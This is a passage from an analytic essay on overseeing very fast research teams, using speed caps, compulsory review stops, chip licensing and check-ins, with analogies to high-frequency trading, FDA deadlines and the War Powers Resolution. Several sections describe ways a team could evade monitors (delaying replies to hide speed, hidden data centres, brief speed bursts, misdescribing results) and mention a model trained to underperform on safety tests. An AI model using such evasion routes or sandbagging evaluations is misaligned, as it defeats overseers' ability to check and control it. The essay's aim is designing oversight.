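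### Hanson's economics of speed

How strongly a team would be tempted to exceed a cap depends on what speed costs and what it earns. The economist Robin Hanson has studied both, on the blog Overcoming Bias and in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book that forecasts a society in which emulations do most of the work. A brain consists of a vast number of slow parts working in parallel, so Hanson expects that running an emulation twice as fast would cost about twice as much, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, cost would rise faster than speed, up to a maximum speed of perhaps a billion times human speed.

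Very slow emulations would also be poor value, because each one needs memory to store its state however slowly it runs. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson's middle estimate is that memory costs as much as processing only when an emulation runs at about a ten-billionth of human speed. At human speed, memory would cost very little compared with processing, so it would hardly deter a team from replacing one fast mind with many slower ones.

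Hanson's wide range assumes future machines built for the purpose. The engineering estimate given earlier goes up to about five, so until someone builds those machines, a cap above that would forbid only speeds that no one can reach.

Hanson lists seven considerations that would decide how fast an emulation runs. Three of them tie its speed to something outside the mind. An emulation that controls a body or a machine needs reactions about as quick as the movements it controls, and gains little from faster ones. People who often talk to each other do best at similar speeds, so emulations would cluster at a few standard speeds. Those who often talk to ordinary humans would run at close to human speed. Signals also take time to travel, so the farther apart emulations are, the slower they must run to avoid annoying pauses in conversation. Emulations at 1,000 times human speed would need to be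 within 15 kilometers of each other to meet comfortably.

The other four factors favor extra speed. Faster minds shorten long projects, which matters most when the economy is doubling quickly or a competitor is working on the same thing. They can out-think the other side in a negotiation, which is more valuable when the negotiation is important. One fast mind can do two closely connected jobs that would otherwise need two people constantly consulting each other. And a worker who sleeps and relaxes at high speed is away from the job only briefly. Weighing all this, Hanson puts the typical speed at about 1,000 times human speed.

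Negotiation and coordination matter most at the top of an organization, so Hanson expects leaders to be faster than the people they direct. A single very fast manager might fill the top thousand posts in a large firm and own much of it too. A faster mind can read a slower one more easily and hide more from it. Overcoming Bias describes front-line managers who temporarily speed up to meet such a boss and have to leave their emotions open to inspection during the meeting. Hanson also expects political rulers to run faster than their citizens.

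Oversight by a slow public would give authority over the team to the slowest people involved, who would also be the easiest to read and out-argue. If the overseers were emulations, they could move to faster hardware for a hearing, but then somebody at normal speed would have to oversee them. A team could appoint a spokesperson who ran at human speed, as Hanson's reasoning suggests it would, but at *k* = 1,000 that person would fall weeks behind their colleagues during a single briefing.

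Hanson assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so his forecast shows how strong the pressure on a cap might be, but leaves open whether a government could resist it. He argues that the ability to run faster would not by itself make an economy grow much faster. The growth would come mainly from stronger competition and from factories that make workers as quickly as they make machines. If so, a country that capped speed but allowed copying might keep most of its growth and escape much of the pressure that Shulman describes. It would still lose ground in races and in research that must be done in sequence.

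### The race for speed in financial markets

No emulations exist yet to slow down, but stock exchanges have decades of experience with traders who compete on speed. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13 (Budish 2023, *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*). Faster links soon made the cable obsolete, and firms now compete over millionths and even billionths of a second.

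In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Cramton, Budish and Shim blame the race for speed on exchanges processing orders one at a time. A trading firm posts a price at which it is willing to buy or sell a share. When public news changes the share's value, the firm tries to withdraw the old price while its competitors try to trade at it. Because the exchange handles these messages in sequence, one firm wins even if all of them saw the news at the same moment and have the same equipment. With *N* equally fast firms, the one that posted the price loses with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or 80% if there are five. Firms protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the race. Faster equipment changed which firms won, but it did not reduce the profit available to them in the data for 2005 to 2011.

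Measuring the total loss was difficult because the usual market records leave out orders that fail. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. They used the failed messages to identify races and who lost them. Traders raced about once a minute for shares in each of the 100 largest companies. The winner's most common lead was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

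The average race was worth about £2, but together the races amounted to a tax of about 0.005% on trading, which would come to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating such races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17%.

Cramton and colleagues propose holding an auction every tenth of a second, in which everyone's orders count as simultaneous and the best price wins. A trader who is ten microseconds faster than the others would have an advantage only when news arrived in the last ten microseconds before an auction, which is about one ten-thousandth of the time. Even then, the fast traders would have to outbid one another. Traders could still buy the fastest computers but would gain almost nothing from them, so regulators would not need to measure anyone's speed.

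### An exchange that slowed trading down

The American exchange IEX adopted a milder remedy, delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds. The delay works because IEX can adjust certain orders already waiting on the exchange before a fast trader's order reaches them. If IEX only delayed everybody equally, whoever sent the first order would still arrive first. *IEX Grows Displayed Market Share* (Basar, 2025) describes a formula that predicts when a price is about to go out of date and moves customers' orders out of the way. Pausing a fast research team would likewise work only if somebody slower could do something useful during the pause.

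The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016. It also decided that other trading venues would have to honor automated prices even if those prices were subject to a small delay. A year later the New York Stock Exchange's parent group copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay on a smaller exchange, NYSE American. IEX then had only about 0.6% of the orders on public display, according to Markets Media's *NYSE American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017). In November 2019 NYSE announced plans to remove the delay from NYSE American, saying that this would improve market quality.

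IEX has since grown. By its own figures, it handled 4.3% of all American share trading and 8.6% of trading on exchanges in the third quarter of 2026. For the large companies in the S&P 500, its share of exchange trading during regular hours was 13.5%. Much of the growth came after 2024, when IEX changed its prices. Basar reports that IEX's share of displayed orders tripled between June 2024 and early 2025 after it introduced new pricing tiers, though its president also credited the delay's protection. The delay has not stopped IEX from competing, but the market share of a single exchange does not show how much the delay helped.

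The law has also protected IEX. The SEC's Rule 611 forbids an exchange from trading at a worse price than another venue is displaying, so competitors cannot ignore a better price on a slower exchange. In 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. The law firm Sidley's newsletter, *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026), raises the possibility that brokers would then disconnect from some venues with little trading. Without the rule, a small exchange that wanted to slow trading down would find it harder to get started.

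### Why other exchanges did not follow

An exchange that ended the races altogether would save investors money and ought to attract their business. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) ask why the large exchanges have not tried. They find that exchanges earn very little from trading itself, about a hundredth of a cent per share from each side of a trade, and far more from selling speed, through fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to the exchanges' own. These sales brought the three main American exchange groups between $675 million and $790 million in 2015.

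In their model, a single exchange that switched to auctions would win customers and make a profit. But its rivals could copy the design, and competition would then push trading fees to zero. No one would be earning anything from speed by that point either, so every exchange would end up worse off than before. An exchange keeps the fast design as long as

*ρΠ* ≤ *F*,

where *Π* is its profit while it is the only one with auctions, *ρ* is the share of the future, by present value, that passes before it can expect imitators, and *F* is what it earns from selling speed. If imitation is quick, *ρ* is close to zero and the fast design survives, even when investors would gain a great deal from replacing it.

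The Chicago Stock Exchange, which had little to lose because its market share was very small, made the only proposal that would have removed the races completely. In 2017 it asked to delay only the orders that exploit out-of-date prices. Larger exchanges opposed the plan, and the NYSE group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. Budish and colleagues think that regulators could break the deadlock without forcing every exchange to change, for instance by giving the first exchange to adopt auctions a year or two of protection from imitators.

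The problem for exchanges is almost the reverse of the race between research teams. Exchanges do well together as long as none of them slows trading, whereas research teams would do well together if all of them went slowly and none broke ranks by speeding up. In both cases, though, some who profit from speed oppose a cap. For a fast research team, these opponents might include the companies that sell its hardware and any sponsor waiting for its results.

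### Where the comparison fails

Investors lose almost nothing when a share price takes a tenth of a second longer to reflect the news, so speed in trading is valuable mainly because it puts one firm ahead of another. A research team's speed may also bring a medicine or a safety method years earlier, so slowing the team can harm the public even when it has no rival.

Customers also have a reason to choose a slower exchange, since it protects them from losses. A research team that accepts a cap offers safety to the public, but its customers might still prefer to get the research sooner from another team. A trader who loses a race can also try again a minute later, whereas a research race for decisive power might happen only once.

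Slowing trading is also easier to enforce than slowing research. Every order has to pass through the exchange's own machines, which can hold it back for a set time. NYSE American's rules required it to check its delay periodically, correct any departure from 350 microseconds, and file a rule change with the SEC before making the delay longer or shorter. Research has no comparable checkpoint where a regulator could delay a team's thinking, so overseers would have to look for evidence of its speed in the hardware.

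### Measuring speed from outside

The obvious things to measure, chips and electricity, indicate how much thinking a team does in total but not how fast any one member thinks. If the hardware and power an emulation needs are proportional to its speed, 200 emulations at *k* = 5 use the same amount as one at *k* = 1,000. An operator with permission for the 200 could pause 199 and run the last one two hundred times faster without changing the electricity reading. Overseers can therefore enforce a cap on total computing power more easily than a cap on speed. A limit on computing power is also the more natural choice for AI-aided teams, whose members think at normal speed, though it loosens whenever better software gets more work out of the same chips.

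Short bursts would be even harder to detect. Hanson notes that hardware able to absorb extra heat might allow brief speedups quite cheaply. If one member of a hundred-person team with a cap of 5 ran at 1,000 for an hour, that member would gain about six weeks of subjective time. The team's electricity use for the month would rise by less than 0.3%, assuming energy use is proportional to speed.

Overseers could try to detect a fast mind by setting it a new problem and timing the answer, but the team could hide its speed by waiting before replying. Overseers could also house the members about 3,000 kilometers apart, which is the limit for comfortable conversation at *k* = 5 if the limit at *k* = 1,000 is 15 kilometers. That would hinder fast conversation between sites, but members could still think fast alone, and each site could secretly run copies of everyone else.

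More reliable evidence would have to come from inspecting the hardware. Inspectors could examine the chips and the links between them before installation, approve only hardware on which no single mind can exceed the cap, and seal it. Others have proposed hardware that stops running unless its permission is renewed, which would need similar access. Hanson similarly thinks emulations could have votes in proportion to their speed, but only with intrusive monitoring, and he expects that a worldwide limit on copying would need strong surveillance that would be hard to manage. A cap on speed would need inspectors at every site capable of running a fast mind, including sites the operator has not declared.

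The reward for cheating grows with the gap between the cap and what the hardware can do. If the cap is *k* = 5, running a mind secretly at *k* = 1,000 for two days gives it as much time to think as 400 days at the cap. A monthly inspection would come far too late. If the hardware could reach only *k* = 10, two secret days would equal only four at the cap, and overseers would have months to notice a pattern of cheating before it amounted to much. A cap is therefore easiest to enforce while the machines are still slow, which is also when a team gives up least by agreeing to it.

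### What a cap would cost against a faster rival

Experiments do not speed up with the team, so a rival's advantage from having no cap would be smaller than the ratio of the two teams' thinking speeds. Suppose that, at normal speed, a project is one-tenth waiting for experiments and nine-tenths thinking. A team would finish about 9.9 times as fast as ordinary researchers at *k* = 1,000 and 8.5 times as fast at *k* = 50. The catch-up formula from the previous section gives how long a leader could keep to a cap before a rival running at *k* = 1,000 caught up.

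| Cap on a leader with a three-month lead | All thinking, no experiments | One-tenth waiting for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 5 | 3.0 months | 4.7 months |
| *k* = 50 | 3.2 months | 21 months |

In theoretical work, either cap would use up the lead almost as fast as stopping altogether. In work that depends on experiments, a leader could keep to a cap of *k* = 50 for well over a year before losing its lead, but a month of public deliberation would still last more than four years for the team. A cap of *k* = 5 would make oversight much easier, but the leader could keep to it for less than five months.

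## Would compulsory stops for review work?

A synchronization point lets a team work at full speed for a while, then makes it wait for its overseers, whereas a speed cap slows the team down all the time. The two rules can reduce a very fast team's research by the same amount, but only the synchronization point gives overseers time to think without the team getting further ahead.

### How a synchronization point works

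The team and its overseers first agree on a trigger for stopping, such as a period of time, an amount of work or a particular kind of result. When the team reaches the trigger, it halts while the overseers review its work since the last stop and decide whether it may continue, must change course or must end the project. If each review took a week, a team at *k* = 1,000 that stopped after every subjective year would work for just under nine hours and then wait a week each time.

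The halt has to cover thinking as well as experiments. If overseers froze only the experiments, a team at *k* = 1,000 would have 19 subjective years to prepare for whatever a one-week review might find. An operator could halt emulations completely by pausing the software and storing its state. A suspended emulation would not experience the wait, so it would not get bored or drift from the public's values. Stopping would therefore mainly hurt the team's position against rivals, although the public would also get the results later.

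Nobody could pause enhanced humans this way, so a week's wait would feel like five weeks to a team of them at *k* = 5. People aided by AI would lose their tools during the halt but keep thinking at the same pace as the public.

Stops also make the overseers' workload more manageable. Without them, the team of ten at *k* = 1,000 in the earlier example needs 1,000 overseers. If the team stops after every subjective year, each review covers 3,650 person-days of work, which 52 of those overseers could check in a week. A faster team would not need more overseers, because it produces nothing new while they read.

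Compulsory stops would also make it harder for a team to finish a forbidden project unnoticed. Ten subjective years of secret work would face about ten reviews, however fast the team was. If each review had an independent 30% chance of uncovering the project, the chance of getting past all ten would be under 3%. But a panel that overlooks something once may well overlook it again for the same reason, which would make the project more likely to escape detection.

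### How much speed a team gives up

Suppose a team does an amount *w* of subjective work between stops, and each review takes a calendar time *r*. One full cycle lasts *w*/*k* + *r*, so the team's effective speed, its average speed once the waiting is counted, is

*w*/(*w*/*k* + *r*).

If a one-week review follows a subjective year of work, a team running at *k* = 1,000 completes the 365 days of work and the review in about 7.4 calendar days, so its effective speed is about 50. A team at *k* = 5 works for 73 days and waits for seven, so its effective speed is about 4.6.

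Effective speed cannot exceed *w*/*r*, which is 52 in this example. Faster hardware shortens the working time *w*/*k*, but the review still takes a week, so Amdahl's law applies again. Raising *k* from 1,000 to a million would increase the effective speed only from 50 to 52.

For a leader with a lead of *L* that stops regularly while an equally fast rival does not, the catch-up formula becomes

*t* = *L*[1 + *w*/(*kr*)],

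where *w*/(*kr*) is the ratio of time spent working to time spent waiting. The table gives the results for a three-month lead, with a one-week review after every subjective year of work.

| Full speed | Effective speed, all thinking | Lead lasts, all thinking | Lead lasts, one-tenth waiting for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 5 | 4.6 | 34 months | 47 months |
| *k* = 50 | 26 | 6.1 months | 21 months |
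| *k* = 1,000 | 50 | 3.2 months | 19 months |

At *k* = 5, the leader could keep stopping for review for almost three years before losing its lead. At *k* = 1,000, either the stops or a cap of 50 would use up that lead almost as fast as giving up work altogether. But under the cap, the team would live through almost a year during each week of review, while a suspended team would experience no time at all. If overseers can enforce either rule on a team of emulations, stops give them better oversight for the same loss of speed.

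As with a cap, stops delay a team much less when its work includes experiments. The last column of the table assumes that no experiments run during reviews. If overseers reviewed the team's theoretical work while an approved experiment was running, the stop might cause no delay. This would not work if the experiment itself was the dangerous part, since overseers would have to finish the review before the experiment began.

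The loss of speed depends only on the ratio of *w* to *r*. A week's review after every year of work slows a team as much as a year's review after every 52 years. The longer review would give a legislature time to hold hearings and vote, but the team would have worked for 52 years before anyone reviewed its work. With week-long reviews, a team at *k* = 1,000 would have to work for 19 subjective years between stops to keep half its full speed, compared with five weeks for a team at *k* = 5.

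### Choosing the trigger

Calendar time is the easiest trigger to check, but faster teams would do more work between stops. If overseers ordered a stop after every calendar week of running, a team at *k* = 5 would do five weeks of work between stops, and a team at *k* = 1,000 would do 19 years. Faster hardware would therefore weaken the rule even if nobody amended it. Using subjective time avoids this problem, but overseers cannot easily measure it from outside, for the same reasons that make a speed cap hard to enforce.

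Overseers could instead stop the team after a fixed amount of computing, which chips can count. Like a cap on total computing power, this would let the team use the whole allowance on one mind, and overseers would have to reduce the allowance as software improved.

A trigger based on results comes closest to what the public cares about. A team might have to stop, for example, when it had a workable design for an AI system more capable than itself. But the team would be the first to know, and could describe the result as something less important. Automatic tests are one possible answer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chips could test an AI model at intervals during training, and halt the training if the model scores above a set level. The paper also warns that a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests,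 and calls preventing this a very difficult open problem.

Combining triggers seems more promising than relying on one. The team would stop for review after using a fixed amount of computing, or sooner if it reached one of the listed results. If the team hid such a result, it could exploit the discovery only until it reached the computing limit.

### Chips that need permission to run

A team that has agreed to stop might not do so. Several researchers have therefore proposed chips that work only while they have current permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing. A regulator issues a license, a digital file that allows a particular chip to do a set amount of work. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key.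 A meter on the chip counts its clock cycles, its calculations or the energy it uses. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new license.

Overseers would create a synchronization point by setting the allowance equal to the work they wanted between stops and signing the next license only after a satisfactory review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a pause button that governments could use even after customers had the chips.

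Permission that expires is more reliable than an order to stop. As Petrie and colleagues note, a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. If the chip needed a license to keep running, blocking the license would only make it stop sooner. A bill that American lawmakers proposed in July 2026 relies on orders instead. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful AI models, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). A company could still decide that disobeying was worth the fine, since a team at *k* = 1,000 would do 2.7 subjective years of work for each day it was fined.

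The designs differ in how hard they would be to defeat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists options ranging from software updates to redesigned chips. At the more secure end, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on, adds to it when it receives a valid license, and subtracts from it with every operation. At zero, it blocks a small but essential part of the chip's work. Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the parts they control. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

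Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would add a separate processor, inside a tamper-proof case, that could check everything going into and out of the AI chip. One of the designers is David Dalrymple, who also proposed uploading alignment researchers. The processor could require licenses from several governments, so that no single government could keep the chips running or shut them down. It could also let chip owners commit to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel it.

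Rivals could exchange such commitments, each binding its own chips only if the other did too. They could agree to renew well before the old commitment expired, so that a refusal would be a warning. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the two sides take turns binding a portion of their chips, as Schelling's donors take turns giving small gifts, so that neither has to bind all its chips first.

### How close the hardware is

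*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) set out a version of offline licensing that chipmakers might introduce within a year, ideally by updating the built-in software on chips already sold. Stronger versions are further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rated hardware off-switches as plausible but without working prototypes. Some of the necessary parts exist. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license, and Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations and checks that its built-in software is genuine. But Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

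American lawmakers are considering a more modest step, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft avoids requiring kill switches and leaves tools such as performance throttling for a later feasibility study. The bill was still pending in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said that month that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could implement the bill's tracking measures. Nvidia's industry association had called the same measures potentially infeasible. Chip tracking would help overseers find a team's hardware, but they would still need another way to stop the team from using it.

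Licensing also has weaknesses that better engineering might reduce but probably not remove. Someone with physical access to a chip could tamper with its meter, and a thief who stole the regulator's secret key could issue licenses to anyone. Chips could also stop by mistake, and because an emulation's chips have to finish each step together, one stopped chip would hold up the rest. If each chip stopped by mistake only once in ten years, an emulation running on 10,000 chips would stop almost three times a day.

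A lost connection could halt legitimate work as well, so Petrie suggests licenses that last for days. A team at *k* = 1,000 could do eight subjective years of work on a three-day license. Overseers who wanted a stop every subjective year would have to issue nine-hour licenses, which would leave little time to repair a fault. The short repair time would matter less than it seems, since the team would spend 95% of its time waiting anyway. At *k* = 5, a license for one subjective year would last 73 days.

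Chips outside the system are probably the most serious problem. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such controls will keep growing until the controls arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three included offline licensing, and four required an authority's approval before a developer trained a model. The paper concluded that the first part of enforcement to fail would be finding hidden chips. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

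Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. A single emulation running at five times human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, according to the engineering estimate given earlier. A secret emulation on present hardware would therefore be just large enough to spot from space, but more efficient hardware could make it small enough to hide. An AI-aided team could already work with much less hardware. A team with a hidden site could stop its declared chips for every review and keep working at the hidden one.

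### What deadlines did to drug reviews

Drug companies have long experience with compulsory stops. They cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved it. This stop has lasted partly because the FDA can keep unapproved drugs off the market, and partly because every company selling there must go through the same review, so none can get ahead by skipping it. Political pressure has focused on how long the review takes rather than on whether to require it.

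The FDA had no deadlines for these reviews in the two decades before 1992. After critics complained that it was too slow, Congress passed a law under which drug companies paid fees for extra staff and the FDA accepted time limits. Since 1997 the limit has been ten months for most drugs and six for those that meet an especially important medical need. Congress renewed the arrangement in 1997, 2002 and 2007. It gave companies faster decisions and the FDA more reviewers.

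The deadlines also changed when the FDA made its decisions. Between 1993 and 2004, a drug was 3.4 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). No such pattern existed in the four decades before the law. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market and severe new warnings. Harvard News Office (2008) put their risk of eventual withdrawal at two to three times that of other drugs.

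Carpenter and colleagues explain this by the different consequences an agency faces for different kinds of mistake. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and Congress can respond by cutting the agency's budget, but a bad approval may take years to come to light, if it ever does. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggest that the review suffers most in its last part, when officials should be discussing a drug's risks and how to warn doctors about them.

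The evidence does not prove that deadlines caused the safety problems, because drugs approved just before a deadline may differ from the rest in other ways. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar drugs, but FDA officials disputed an earlier study of the same question. The deadlines may also have done more good than harm if they brought useful medicines to patients sooner.

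A recent FDA pilot program went much further in trying to speed up reviews. It gave priority vouchers to selected drugs and aimed to finish their reviews in one to two months. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called this timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to the professional society RAPS in *DIA*. The agency awarded 22 vouchers, but none after its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May 2026. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the FDA has quietly shelved the program. The health department says it is continuing, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*.

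Reviews also depend on having enough reviewers. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before. A government could weaken a compulsory stop without changing the law by cutting review staff, particularly if the remaining reviewers had to decide by a deadline.

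Pressure to shorten reviews would be much stronger for a very fast team, because its sponsor would have far more to gain. Cutting the review from a week to a day would raise the effective speed of a team at *k* = 1,000 from 50 to 267. For a team at *k* = 5, the same cut would raise it only from 4.6 to 4.9. The faster team's reviewers would also have less time to keep up with the work, even before any cut.

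### When approval becomes routine

With a one-week review after every subjective year, overseers of a team at *k* = 1,000 would make about 50 decisions a year. If the first hundred reviews found nothing wrong, reviewers would expect the same of the next one and might read it less carefully. They would also face the flood-plain problem whenever they considered refusing. Licensing hardware, which can stop the team until somebody signs a new license, does not solve this because the reviewer can sign without reading the work.

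Overseers could make fewer decisions by holding longer reviews less often. With a four-week review after every four subjective years, the team's effective speed would stay the same and overseers would make about 12 decisions a year. However, a mistake or a change in the team's values could go unnoticed for four times as long.

It would also help to keep the reviewers' budget and careers independent of how quickly they approve the work, so that they do not share the FDA's incentives. Overseers could test whether reviewers were still paying attention by planting known faults in some of the material and counting how many the reviewers found. If reviewers started to miss them, the overseers would know that approval had become routine before a real fault got through.

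Reviewers also need an option between full approval and shutting the team down, or they may approve work they have doubts about. Licenses make this easy because they can allow any amount of work. A reviewer who was uneasy about a team at *k* = 1,000 could sign a license for six months of work instead of a year. That would cut the team's effective speed to about 25, and the next review would come after half as much work.

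## What can regular check-ins achieve while the work goes on?

Check-ins delay a team much less than compulsory stops, because the team keeps working while its overseers read its reports. A team with a rival close behind therefore has less reason to abandon check-ins. But overseers hear only about work already done, and by the time they respond, the team may have done much more.

### How much a report covers

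Suppose a team at *k* = 1,000 reports every month and spends a subjective month preparing each report. The preparation takes about 44 minutes of calendar time, a thousandth of the team's working time. By the catch-up formula, an equally fast rival would need 250 years to close a three-month lead, compared with 3.2 months if the team stopped for a calendar week after every subjective year. A team at *k* = 5 that spends a subjective week on each monthly report loses about 5% of its speed, and its three-month lead lasts more than five years.

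The table shows how much work each report would cover and how many reports would be due during a secret project that takes ten subjective years and needs no experiments.

| Time between reports | Work covered at *k* = 5 | Reports during the project | Work covered at *k* = 1,000 | Reports during the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 5 days | 730 | 2.7 years | 3 or 4 |
| One week | 5 weeks | 104 | 19 years | 1 at most |
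| One month | 5 months | 24 | 83 years | Usually none |

If the team had to stop for review after every subjective year, the same project would face about ten reviews at any speed. A team at *k* = 1,000 that reports monthly has an 88% chance of starting and finishing the project between two consecutive reports.

More frequent reports would leave less time for secret work but would not help overseers respond. At *k* = 1,000, a team would have to report about every nine hours to provide one report per subjective year. If overseers took a week to study the first report, about 19 more would be waiting when they finished. At *k* = 5, overseers could take a month to study a report and another to act, and still have most of the secret project's two years left.

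### Patrols and fire alarms

Overseers also have to decide whether to look for problems themselves or wait for somebody to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) calls these approaches police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress examines an agency's work on its own initiative, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies or holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). With fire alarms, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain when it misbehaves. This takes far fewer resources, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a legislature relying on complaints has not necessarily given up on oversight.

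Oversight that relies on complaints works only if somebody outside can tell that something is wrong. A company knows at once when an agency treats it unfairly. But if a research team designs a dangerous AI system inside its own data center, people outside may not notice until someone uses it. Complaints would be more useful for visible harms, such as a faulty product.

Members of the team could alert the overseers themselves if they had a channel their colleagues could not block. This is quite plausible for people aided by AI, who go home each night to the same world as everyone else. But an emulation at *k* = 1,000 might have to report people it had lived with for decades, then wait years of subjective time for a reply.

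Routine inspection therefore suits a very fast team better. Overseers could not read everything, but they could read a random sample. Checking all the work of the team of ten at *k* = 1,000 would take 1,000 overseers, so 50 overseers could read 5% of it. If one member spent ten subjective years on a forbidden project, and one day's work in every hundred revealed it, the overseers would have about an 85% chance of sampling at least one of those days. If the member hid the project better, so that only one day's work in a thousand revealed it, the chance would fall to 17%. The overseers would also have to read each sample almost immediately, because the project would be over in less than four calendar days.

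### Half a century of reports on war

The United States has had a check-in rule for the use of its armed forces since 1973, when Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025), a president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war must notify Congress within 48 hours, giving the reasons, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. The president must end the involvement after 60 days unless Congress authorizes it or extends the deadline, but can take another 30 days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely. While the deployment continues, the president must report to Congress again at least every six months.

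The War Powers Resolution addresses a gap in speed: a president can order an attack within hours, while Congress may debate for weeks. Bridgeman (2020), in *War Powers Resolution Reporting*, notes that the Constitution gives Congress the decision to go to war because it acts more slowly. The resolution's 60-day clock resembles a chip license that expires, because the permission runs out without any action by Congress, but no mechanism then stops the fighting.

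Presidents have mostly sent the reports. Bridgeman counted 105 by the end of 2019, and the total had passed 125 by December 2025, according to the Reiss Center's *2025 Year in Review* (2025). But only one of the first 105, on the 1975 rescue of an American ship from Cambodian forces, named the clause that starts the clock. Bridgeman classes 38 of them as reports of actual or imminent hostilities. In 17 of those cases the action lasted only a day or two, so it was over before Congress received the report. In 19 of the other 21, the president said only that the operation would end when its mission was complete. The next report is not due until six months after the first, four months after the clock should have run out.

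Presidents who wanted to continue an operation past 60 days have usually argued that the clock was not running. They have room to argue this because the law does not define "hostilities". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), by critics of the present administration's reading of the law, describes two versions of the argument. One is that the operation does not amount to hostilities. The Obama administration made this claim about its bombing of Libya in 2011, partly because American forces had a supporting role and faced little danger. The Trump administration made it in November 2025 about strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs, although it had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September.

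The other version treats one long conflict as several short ones, each with its own time limit. During clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration sent six reports over almost ten months. In the last three, it described the incident as closed or used similar wording. In 1993 the Clinton administration argued that the limit applied only to sustained fighting, and therefore not to the intermittent clashes in Somalia.

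The latest test began in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites. The Senate then rejected, by 53 votes to 47, a resolution requiring approval for further action (Ruhl 2026, *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*). A full-scale war with Iran followed on February 28, 2026. CBS News reported that Trump notified Congress on March 2, so the deadline fell on May 1. That day Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" with a ceasefire on April 7. But the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports, and on April 19 it had fired on an Iranian ship and seized it.

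In June both houses passed a resolution calling on Trump to end the war. It was probably not binding, because it did not go to the president for signature, and a 1983 Supreme Court decision cast doubt on such resolutions. The next day the Senate rejected a similar measure that would have been binding. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that two Republicans changed their votes, saying they wanted to leave room for negotiations. American strikes resumed on July 7, and Trump sent a new 48-hour notice. In November the Senate voted 51 to 48 to reject another resolution, which the House had passed. Project Euthyna's *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51* (2026) reports Senator Tim Kaine's complaint that the president had not complied with the June resolution. Opponents of these measures have defended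 the war as a response to Iranian attacks.

Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn't actually constrain presidents* (2026) calls the 60-day limit "a toothless milestone". Bridgeman's data allow a more favorable reading of the period before 2020. Until the war with Iran, Congress had authorized every major war since Vietnam, and the limit may have encouraged presidents to seek approval, though there could be other explanations.

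Presidents have kept sending Congress reports, which takes little effort, but have found ways around the deadline, which could force them to end a war. A fast team would have similar incentives. Its overseers could avoid some of the trouble by tying reports to something the team cannot redefine, such as the amount of computing it has used. They would also need the power to stop the team without giving its sponsor a veto. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to override a president's veto and end a war.

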